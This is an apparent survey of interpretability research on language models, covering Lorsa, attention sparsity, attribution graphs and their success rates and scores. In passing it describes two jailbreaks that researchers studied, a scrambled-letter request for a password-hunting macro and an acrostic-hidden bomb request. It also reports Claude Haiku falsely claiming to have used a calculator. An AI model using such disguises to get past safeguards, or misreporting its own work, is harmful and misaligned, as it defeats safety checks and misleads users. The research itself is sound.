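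The 6,000 units in a Pythia layer therefore share only 96 attention patterns. He and colleagues acknowledge that a group of units with a shared QK circuit is almost identical to an ordinary attention head, except that its outputs are sparse. They still treat the units as separate heads because units in the same group often have related but distinct functions, and in some groups the functions have no clear connection.

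The researchers tested whether Lorsa merely copies the original heads' QK circuits and learns something new only on the output side. When they fixed Lorsa's QK weights to the original ones, 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output remained unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned its own QK weights from a random start. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original weights do not contain. But the difference is only about one percentage point, so most of Lorsa's accuracy does not depend on finding new attention patterns.

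### How readable are the units?

He et al. compared Lorsa with attention-output SAEs of the same size on Pythia-160M. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the passages where a unit or feature was most active and wrote a description of it. GPT-4o then used the description to predict activations on eight other passages, four with strong activations and four chosen at random. The researchers ran a similar test on the contributions of the source positions.

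With 100 units and 100 features per layer, this gave 24 comparisons over the model's 12 layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. At the researchers' 5% level, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance, so the result supports only rough equality. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers. The test measures whether a description predicts when a unit is active and which tokens contribute, but not whether the description explains why the QK circuit selects those tokens.

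Some Lorsa units behave like well-known kinds of attention head, including induction heads, name movers and heads that suppress copying. The ICLR version of the paper adds a new kind, which performs induction on characters within tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also found units that attend from every later token in a passage to words on one topic, such as the presidency. They suggest that these units keep the model's predictions on topic, but have not tested this.

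The clearest examples come from arithmetic. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", six units in layers 15 and 16 carry information about the two numbers to the last position. He and colleagues tried every pair of numbers on a 100-by-100 grid to see when each unit is active:

| Number in the prompt | One unit is active for numbers | Another for numbers | A third for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | From 27 to 43 | Ending in 4, 5 or 6 | Ending in 6, 7 or 8 |
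| 62 | From 38 to 63 | From 55 to 99 | Ending in 2 |

No single unit identifies either number, but each set of three does. In the first set, one unit limits the number to between 27 and 43, and 6 is the only last digit that the other two both allow, so the number must be 36. Similarly, the second number must lie between 55 and 63 and end in 2, so it must be 62. This explains how the two numbers reach the position where the model has to produce its answer, but not how the model adds them.

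The same units also show that a label can depend on the task. The unit that is active when the second number ends in 2 follows that rule only in addition. In subtraction, it is active when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication, when the second number is 2 or 12. A researcher who had looked only at addition would have given it a label that is wrong for multiplication.

### What Lorsa misses

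Another weakness of Lorsa is that most of its units are inactive, which wastes most of the computation. He and colleagues could not fix this by adjusting the training settings. Having too many units doesn't explain the problem well, since properly configured SAEs of the same size have few inactive features when trained on the residual stream or MLP outputs.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* offers a partial remedy. Attention outputs occupy only part of the available space, so a unit that starts training with random directions may point largely outside that part. The researchers assigned each group of Lorsa units to one original head, started the units with that head's QK weights, and placed their initial value and output vectors inside the space the head uses. With the other training settings unchanged, far fewer parameters were inactive and the reconstruction improved.

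Lorsa's errors also resemble those of SAEs trained on the same attention layers. They tend to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens, and to point in similar directions. He et al. suggest that attention outputs may contain something neither method can capture. If so, agreement between Lorsa and an SAE is weaker evidence than agreement between two methods with unrelated errors.

In their early attempts, the researchers also failed to find Lorsa units that work together through queries and keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do. A replacement for attention should ideally reveal such connections.

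### Graphs with attention nodes

In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, combined it with transcoders. In its software library, *Llamascopium*, the team calls the result a complete replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLP layers and Lorsa replaces the attention layers. The ICLR paper on Lorsa had already reported clean circuits from an early attempt at this in a toy transformer.

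Since April 2026, anyone has been able to generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced the release with a new version of the Dallas graph, in which triangles represent Lorsa units and circles represent transcoder features. Judging by the names of the released files, each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa units, with 64 active per token.

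In the new graph, information from Dallas reaches the end of the prompt through a Lorsa unit that has its own page of examples. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* also lists the features and query-key feature pairs that contributed most to the unit's attention. The graphs therefore address both gaps that Kamath and colleagues described, namely which part of the attention layer carried the information and why it attended there.

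However, a complete replacement model explains the attention patterns that Lorsa learned, which need not arise in the same way as the original model's. Lorsa is trained only to match the attention layer's output, and two layers can produce similar outputs while attending to different tokens. For instance, if an earlier layer has copied "Texas" to several positions, a Lorsa unit could retrieve it from a different position than the original head does. To rule this out, researchers need to change the relevant features in the original model's queries and keys, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Aunt Sally".

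Replacing attention also adds another source of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that transcoders only approximate the MLP layers. In a complete replacement model, the attention layers are approximations too. Kamath and colleagues had already abandoned graphs with multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs because errors accumulated. Lorsa would have to avoid the same problem over all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B for its graphs to be more informative than ordinary ones.

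### One behaviour in many pieces

Luger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, which is that all three give each feature or unit a single output direction. This can work for a polysemantic head, because unrelated behaviours usually write in different directions. It can also work for a behaviour spread over several heads, because their outputs add up to one vector. But copying and succession each need many output directions, so these methods have to split each behaviour into many pieces, even though it might make more sense as one.

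The published examples of Lorsa units fit this objection. He and colleagues list separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations, on the fragment "ve", after "and" or "with", and in Italian. Three units in the same layer of Pythia-160M share the description "abbreviations in parentheses". Someone who saw only the list might not realise that much of it could come from one rule, finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed.

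For explaining a single prompt, a unit for repeating last names may be more useful than a general induction unit, because its label identifies what was copied. Splitting induction into such specific units is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how the layer works in general, or to predict what it will do with a word that has no unit of its own. Researchers could try to merge these units afterwards. Jermyn and colleagues found that many induction features in their multi-token transcoders drew on the original heads in nearly identical proportions, which makes them easy to group. But the sizes of such groups vary smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which to stop merging.

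Luger et al. also object that the QK side remains high-rank. A Lorsa unit has one readable output direction, but its rule for where to attend is 64-dimensional and shared with 63 other units. He et al. had already named this as a significant limitation of Lorsa. They hoped that low-dimensional QK circuits would become possible, but also considered that some units may need many dimensions, as induction does to match many different tokens. If so, the high rank is a property of the behaviour, and a better training method will not remove it.

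Luger and colleagues suggest testing these methods on a few early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a natural choice, since a good decomposition should assign its three behaviours to different units. This would be a better check of whether the units are the right ones than scoring how readable each unit is.

### Retraining the model to attend less

The methods described so far are used to find a simpler description of a model without changing it. Draye and colleagues instead trained existing models further so that their attention heads attend to as few tokens as possible. They applied this to GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

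A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary head always moves a little information from every earlier position. The researchers added a gate for every pair of positions, which is either 0 or 1. The probability that it is open depends on the same match between query and key that determines the attention score:

probability(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−q(i) · k(j)))

The head multiplies each softmax weight by its gate, so a closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a chosen limit on the model's prediction loss. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below this limit and eases when the loss exceeds it.

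After training, only 0.22% of the possible connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo remained open. GPT-2 processed passages of 64 tokens, so an average head had fewer than ten open connections per passage, and most tokens received nothing from it. The prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, which means the (geometric) average probability of the correct next token fell by roughly 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

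The retrained models were much easier to analyse. When GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, 9 heads in the retrained model accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks and both models, the retrained models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. The retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an average edge. Calculating which heads carry the edges of a graph took minutes instead of hours, because the researchers could skip closed gates, which contribute exactly nothing.

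The gates leave fewer attention connections to explain, but each remaining one still depends on a full-rank QK circuit. In the example about the opposite of "large", the researchers still had to work out which features influenced the queries and keys of the five remaining heads. They did not build graphs for OLMo because training a cross-layer transcoder for it would have been too expensive, so the feature-level evidence comes only from GPT-2 and short passages.

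Retraining may also have replaced some of the original model's steps, because it encouraged the model to give the same predictions through fewer connections. A circuit found in the sparse GPT-2 is therefore only a hypothesis about the ordinary one. The approach is most useful if a developer is willing to deploy the sparse version itself, accepting the loss in performance in exchange for a model that is easier to inspect.

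### Models with few weights

Researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero by the end of training. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few channels of the residual stream. Sparsity could also make an attention head easier to explain, since fewer query and key weights would determine its attention scores.

The model that OpenAI released with Neuronpedia in April 2026 handles only Python code. Lin and colleagues had to simplify an existing collection of Python programs before using them to display the model's features, because the comments, variable names and strings contained words that the model had not been trained on. The model is much further from a usable language model than the sparse version of OLMo, but its training data were so narrow that this gap doesn't show how much the sparse weights reduce its capability.

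The public tool for exploring this model covers only its MLP layers, so it does not yet help with attention. It also comes with a warning that the work has not been fully validated. Even in this simplified model, one neuron can have two meanings. For example, one neuron has strong positive activations on the keyword "for" and strong negative ones on the built-in function "sorted", so each neuron needs two labels.

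Because so few weights remain, Arnau Marin Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to explain them individually. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code, and examine the samples where the change is largest. Their goal, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, is to write a search pattern or a short Python function that correctly predicts when a given weight matters. This is much stricter than requiring a readable label, because a vague description would fail.

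## Why do attribution graphs give insight on only about a quarter of prompts?

Frozen attention patterns are one of several reasons an attribution graph can leave the interesting part of an answer unexplained. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also listed the kinds of prompt on which the method tends to fail, and most of these kinds would be difficult even if researchers fully understood attention.

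### What the estimate measures

The figure of about a quarter is the researchers' own impression. They wrote that the share was difficult to quantify precisely, and they didn't report how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, what counted as a satisfying insight or whether a second person agreed.

The measured share could change a lot depending on which prompts someone tries and how many. Someone who tries mostly short factual questions will probably get insight more often than someone who tries legal contracts. If 25 out of 100 randomly chosen prompts gave insight, the true rate would plausibly lie between about 18 and 34%. If 5 out of 20 did, the range would be about 11 to 47%.

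The estimate measures how often the researchers could satisfactorily describe what the model had done, not how often their descriptions were correct. Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and Anthropic gives the same warning about short, simple prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues defend their reliance on case studies by comparing the method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. This is a reasonable way to judge a method for finding new mechanisms, but it is less helpful to someone who has to explain a particular answer and wants to know how likely the method is to work on it.

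### Choosing cases among the successes

All the main case studies come from prompts on which attribution graphs gave insight. Lindsey and colleagues call the case studies "undoubtedly a biased sample", because the tools' limitations determined which prompts the researchers could explain.

Publishing only the readable graphs can give a misleading picture of the model even if every published graph is correct. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 prompts through a short chain of steps that people can name, and the other 800 by adding up many weak cues. If graphs are readable for 160 of the short-chain prompts and 90 of the others, researchers get insight on 250 prompts, or a quarter. Short chains then make up 64% of the readable cases, although the model uses them on only 20% of all prompts.

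Lindsey and colleagues are mostly careful not to generalize from their cases, which they describe as existence proofs, and they limit their claims to the specific examples they studied. But they also write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" goes through several reasoning steps internally, and a selection of successful cases can't show how often it does so.

The researchers' medical examples give some idea of what selection can leave out. For the main one, they deliberately chose a simple case with textbook symptoms. A pregnant patient has high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and Haiku suggests asking about visual disturbances. The graph is easy to follow. Features for the patient's condition activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activate features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia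 features, Haiku instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

In a less clear case from the same paper, a man has fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. The shortness of breath and swollen ankles clearly activate features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promote the answer, but they get only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They found that Haiku generally seems to use many heuristics at once on such prompts, some of which make more clinical sense than others.

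Choosing prompts for their readable graphs weakens the claim that a mechanism exists much less than the claim that it is common. Replacing Texas with California changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, and that result holds however many other prompts the researchers failed to explain. To show that a mechanism is common, they need experiments on prompts they did not choose for readable graphs.

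The study of rhyming poems includes such an experiment. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line that ended in "habit". The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

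This is good evidence that a planned word usually shapes the line once its features are active, but it doesn't show how often the model makes such a plan without help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may have improvised or planned a word for which the transcoder had no feature. The graph would show no planned word in either case.

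The same uncertainty affects a prompt that requires the cosine of 23,423. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The model was probably guessing, but the researchers acknowledge that it could have done computation their method can't detect.

### Long answers, long prompts and long chains of steps

An attribution graph explains a single output token. This is enough when the answer depends on one word, such as "Austin", and researchers can sometimes find a decisive word in a longer response. For example, Haiku learned in training to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues used the first "I" to study the decision to refuse.

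Many responses have no single token that captures the model's reasoning, because the reasoning develops over several sentences or paragraphs. Finding out why a model recommended one job candidate over another might require graphs for dozens of tokens, and many of those graphs would mostly show how the model handled grammar.

Long prompts are difficult too. In March 2025 Anthropic had not scaled the method beyond about 100 tokens. Better engineering could raise this limit, but graphs of longer prompts are also harder to read. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and a 100-token prompt about 23,500. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features, so the longer prompt has about 25 times as many. Pruning removes most of the graph, but labelling and grouping the remaining features could still take a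 researcher more than an hour, even for the fairly simple prompts in the paper.

The method also loses some information at each internal step, so problems that require many steps are harder to trace. Suppose 80% of the input to every feature comes from other readable features and 20% from error nodes. A researcher could then trace 64% of the influence back through two steps, but only 26% through six. The method therefore works best on easy problems, which adds to the bias in the published cases.

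### Unusual text

A transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure people, rare topics or distorted language, so error nodes dominate the graphs for such prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example. A user asked Haiku to write an Office macro that would search for passwords, but scrambled some letters and capitalised others at random. Haiku refused. The graph had refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

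This weakness matters for safety research because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often disguise their requests. A larger transcoder would have features for more concepts, but it probably could not learn one for every way of distorting a sentence.

### When the model does not do something

Attribution graphs show only the features that were active, which keeps them small. But sometimes a feature matters because other features have suppressed it.

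Lindsey and colleagues found an example by comparing two questions. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replies with an apology that it has no record of such a person. In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Declining to answer seems to be the default, because these features get input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant. They get further input from features for unfamiliar names.

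In the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. With invented numbers and an activation threshold of 1, the inputs to one of these features might look like this:

| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Features for a conversation with an assistant | 4 | 4 |
| Features for unfamiliar names | 3 | 0 |
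| Features for known people and answers | 0 | −6 |
| Total input | 7 | −2 |
| Activation | 7 | 0 |

An ordinary graph for the Jordan prompt would omit this feature because its activation is 0, so the graph would show how Haiku arrives at "Basketball" but not why it answers at all. The researchers found the suppression because they already knew from the Batkin prompt which features to look for, and could calculate the inputs to those features in the Jordan prompt.

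The researchers then activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. This supports the explanation, but other experiments fitted it less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, and most of the interesting effects required activations much stronger than those in the original prompts. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

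The mechanism also helps explain why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one he did not co-author. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It seems to have recognised his name and responded as if it could also recall one of his papers.

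It is hard to explain why a model failed to refuse a request for the same reason. One user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and got Haiku to start giving instructions for making one. The graph showed what made the model begin its sentence, but not why the features for harmful requests had barely activated. The researchers compared it with the graph for a direct request and hypothesized that the model had worked out the word but had not yet connected it with the request for instructions.

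To test this, researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at the word "bomb", and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word, however strongly, never made refusal the most likely response. The experiment worked only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, so the missing refusal also involved a mechanism that attribution graphs leave out because they hold those patterns fixed.

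Comparing prompts works only if a researcher can think of a suitable pair, which requires some idea of what is missing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, which would switch off each active feature in turn and check whether any inactive features become active. A 20-token prompt in Haiku would need about 4,700 such tests. Even then, the search could miss a feature that several others suppress at once, because switching off any one of them would not activate it.

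Finally, the researchers list prompts whose answer copies an earlier word, as in "Aunt Sally". The model does this copying mostly through attention.

### Has the share risen since 2025?

Later studies show that attribution graphs can be useful on other models, but they have mostly used tasks where the method was likely to work. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. It then built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Researchers had already shown that MLP layers do much of the computation for this task, so it suited a method that replaces those layers.

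The researchers selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely outputs, tested them on about 100 versions of the prompt with different years, and presented those that were especially clear or interesting. Some of these features did not behave as the graph for 1711 suggested. The feature that contributed most to the output "18" promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, and could promote 62 even when the war had begun in 1790. Yet in ordinary text it was most active before later dates, which suggests that it compares years. Another feature contributed only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. A satisfying graph for one prompt may therefore describe a mechanism that works differently on a nearly identical prompt.

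In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning more systematically, in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires it to have already planned the word "accountant". They computed an attribution graph for every example and used a fixed rule to find features for the planned word.

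The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where the models had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. This is much broader evidence than a single graph, but the task is very simple, with one decisive token and a short prompt.

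The results differed for rhyming couplets, where the researchers computed graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, features for the required sound were active at the end of the first line and later helped produce the rhyme. Changing these features made the 14-billion-parameter model use a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy when it rhymed normally. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't prepare for it any better than the original words had. Even this model seldom planned a whole line as Haiku had with "rabbit".

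These models may be too small to plan in this way, and the rule for finding rhyme features missed some. Still, the difference shows that it would have been risky to conclude from Haiku's poems that language models in general plan their lines. Hanna and Ameisen labelled only a subset of their graphs by hand, and in their main results they don't report what share of all the graphs gave a satisfactory explanation.

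They also suggest a way to deal with responses that have no decisive token. A graph can start from any direction in the model's internal state, not only from an output token, so a researcher could find a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing or making a particular recommendation, and trace what contributed to it. The result would depend on finding the right direction, and they note that few researchers have tried this.

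Another approach gives up features to handle much longer outputs. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to score how much each input token contributed to a whole passage of output. This is difficult for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Pan and colleagues tested an existing method on Qwen-3 8B, using questions for which they knew the important input tokens. When the model answered directly, the method ranked 26% of these important tokens in the top tenth of all input tokens. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the share fell below 10%, because the method gave most of the credit to the reasoning tokens.

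Their method, FlashTrace, handles all the output tokens in a passage S together. For one attention head, the contribution of an earlier token j is

contribution(j → S) = O V x(j) · Σ pattern(i, j), summed over all positions i in S

The vector O V x(j) is the same for every output token, so FlashTrace needs to calculate it only once. If three output tokens attend to an input token with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, FlashTrace multiplies the vector by their sum, 0.8, instead of handling each separately. It then takes the reasoning tokens with high scores as a new target and repeats the calculation, which carries the credit back to the original input. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace is more than 130 times faster than existing methods, and that even one repetition makes the scores more accurate.

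FlashTrace can show that an answer depended on a particular sentence in a long document, but not what the model computed from that sentence. It also takes the attention patterns as given. Because it adds up contributions across output tokens, it can hide effects that cancel between them. It may be most useful to circuit researchers for finding the few places in a long response where an attribution graph is worth building.

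None of these studies gives a new success rate to compare with the 2025 estimate. QK attribution has explained several prompts on which the original graphs were of little use, so the success rate has probably risen for prompts that depend on attention. But these prompts were also selected as examples, so we can't tell from them how much it has risen.

### How to measure a success rate

To measure the share properly, researchers would need a random sample of prompts from a stated source, such as ordinary requests to a chatbot, and a fixed rule for choosing which output token to explain. They would also have to count prompts that are too long for the method as failures. With 200 prompts, a success rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

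Researchers would also need a definition of success that doesn't depend on whether someone finds the graph satisfying. For instance, two researchers could study each graph separately and predict how several changes to the prompt or to the model's features would affect the answer. The explanation would count as a success only if both researchers' predictions were mostly correct. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. At two hours per graph, the whole test would take 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person.

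A control group should make the same predictions from the prompt and the answer alone. Anyone who knows the state capitals can predict that replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" will change "Austin" to "Sacramento", so a correct prediction is evidence that the graph is informative only if people do worse without the graph.

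## How much of the computation on a prompt does a graph capture?

Testing whether people understand a graph takes weeks, so researchers usually judge graphs by metrics that a computer can calculate. These metrics measure how much of the model's computation passes through features and how much the features miss. They don't depend on whether anyone can interpret the features. A graph can score well on one metric and badly on another.

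### Reconstruction error

The simplest number compares a transcoder's estimate ŷ of an MLP layer's output with the true output y:

error = (average of ‖y − ŷ‖²) / (average of ‖y − ȳ‖²)

Here ȳ is the layer's average output, so a transcoder that always produced the average would have an error of 100%. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the research model 18L and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku CLT therefore misses roughly a fifth of the MLP layers' output.

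An average error over layers can hide large differences between them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a CLT on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with the same number of active features in every layer. The CLT's error was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers and under 4% in the last. It was highest, at more than 40%, in layers 15 to 19, in the middle of the model, where features tend to be most abstract.

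The size of the errors also varies between texts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that SAEs often reconstruct a model's state less accurately on inputs unlike their training data. This may be why error nodes dominated the graph for the scrambled macro request.

A low error doesn't show that a transcoder has found the right features either. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*, using a small model trained on children's stories. Only eight neurons in each of the model's MLP layers are active on any given token, so the true parts of each layer's output are known. A transcoder with as many features as the layer had neurons reached an error of 1%. But when the researchers matched each neuron's output vector to the most similar feature, the average cosine similarity was only 0.709.

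*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a related result for SAEs in the very simple case where all activations lie along one direction. Two features at equal angles on opposite sides of that direction add up to a multiple of it, so together they can reproduce the activations exactly, whatever the angle between them. Infinitely many SAEs therefore have zero error, and the active features of one can be almost at right angles to those of another.

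### What the errors contain

A larger dictionary of features would gradually remove error nodes if they mostly represented rare concepts. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from its input activation. The map explained about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72% across SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs fail to learn many linear directions that a larger dictionary could in principle represent.

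The other part, which they call nonlinear error, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, if the number of active features per token was held fixed. A new SAE trained only on this error reconstructed it poorly and learned less interpretable features. The error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so the researchers could not dismiss it as harmless noise. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

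Training SAEs on a single domain reduces their error somewhat. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2 9B on clinical text alone. On such text, they left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. These results are for SAEs, so the proportions may differ for the transcoder errors in an attribution graph.

### Running the replacement model on its own

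The size of an error doesn't reliably show whether it changes the model's answer. The most direct test is to run the replacement model without correcting its errors and compare its most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model (18L), the two agreed on 50% of a filtered set of prompts that was harder than ordinary text.

Top-token agreement is a demanding test because a mistake in any layer can change the answer. It is also crude, since the top token can stay the same while the other probabilities change a lot, and a small error can change it when two tokens are almost tied. Researchers also use the KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical.

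The corrected model behind an attribution graph always gives the original output, so neither number describes the graph directly. The relevant measure for a graph is how much of the influence on the answer comes from the corrections.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores based on the influence matrix that they also use for pruning. If A(v, u) is the share of node v's input that comes directly from node u, by absolute value, this matrix adds up the influence along paths of every length:

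B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The sum ends after finitely many terms because paths only run forwards through the model.

Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token embedding or an error node, because nothing feeds into these nodes. The **replacement score** is the share that ends at embeddings:

replacement = Σ B(output, e), summed over all token embeddings e

The **completeness score** looks at one step at a time. Let c(v) be the share of v's direct input that comes from embeddings and features rather than error nodes. The score averages c(v) over the features and the output, weighting each by its influence on the output:

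completeness = Σ B(output, v) · c(v) / Σ B(output, v)

The output has a weight of 1 in both sums. If a graph explains several possible output tokens, the method weights them by their probabilities.

Take a tiny graph with one feature. The output gets 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node, while the feature gets 0.6 from tokens and 0.4 from another error node. The influences on the output are:

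| Source | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Tokens | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Error node feeding the feature | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The replacement score is 0.48, and the two error nodes account for the remaining 0.52. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and an explained share of 0.8, and the feature has a weight of 0.8 and an explained share of 0.6:

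completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.28 / 1.8 ≈ 0.71

Completeness is higher because it counts the step from the feature to the output as explained, even though the feature's own input is 40% error. The replacement score counts only paths that run back to the prompt without reaching an error node, so it tends to fall as paths get longer.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". The CLT graph for this single prompt has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37. The CLT's shorter paths probably explain much of the gap, since errors can enter at fewer steps. Part of the CLT's advantage may therefore come from merging steps that the model performs separately.

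### What a high score can hide

Because the scores use absolute values, they don't reflect cancellation between inputs. Suppose a feature gets +6 and −5 from other features and +1 from an error node. Its net input is 2, half of which comes from the error node. By absolute value, the error node accounts for only 1 out of 12, so 92% of the input counts as explained.

A feature also counts as explained in these scores even if nobody can interpret it. A graph made from all of a model's neurons would have a replacement score of 1, since there is no error left, but it would be far too dense to read. Scores are therefore only comparable between graphs with a similar number of active features. The attention patterns are also frozen, so a graph for a multiple-choice question could score 1 without showing why the heads attended to the right option.

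Scores from different sets of prompts may not be comparable either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calculated both scores, using a different kind of SAE, for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with the length of the conversation, even though longer conversations are no easier for a person to understand. The researchers have not established why.

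### The cost of a readable graph

An unpruned graph has the highest scores but is usually impossible to read. To measure the cost of pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors and calculate the scores again. The usual tenfold cut in the number of nodes generally lowers completeness by only about a fifth. Their graphs for one acronym prompt show how the cost rises:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
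|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by 0.04. Removing 28 nodes, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node.

Another way to get a smaller graph is to train the transcoder to use fewer features. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on GPT-2 small and found that neither worked best alone. They recommend training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. Pruning can then keep the features that matter for a particular prompt.

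On long prompts, researchers may have to limit a graph's size even before pruning it. Hanna and Ameisen traced the inputs of only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

The simplified diagrams that researchers publish are even smaller than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues select a few groups of features from the pruned graph and leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". They deliberately don't calculate how much of the answer the remaining groups explain. A full graph accounts for every input to the output, although it assigns some of them to error nodes. A simplified diagram is meant to show only that certain paths contributed, so it can't show that nothing else mattered.

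Neuronpedia scores such selections, but it calculates the scores differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the website's completeness and replacement scores count only the features that a user has grouped. A low score may mean that the user selected few features, even if the transcoder missed very little.

### One budget for all layers

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, released the newest attempt to raise the scores. The usual CLT controls the number of active features with a penalty, which makes it hard to hit a chosen number. A simpler rule, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in every layer, but this gives easy layers as many as difficult ones.

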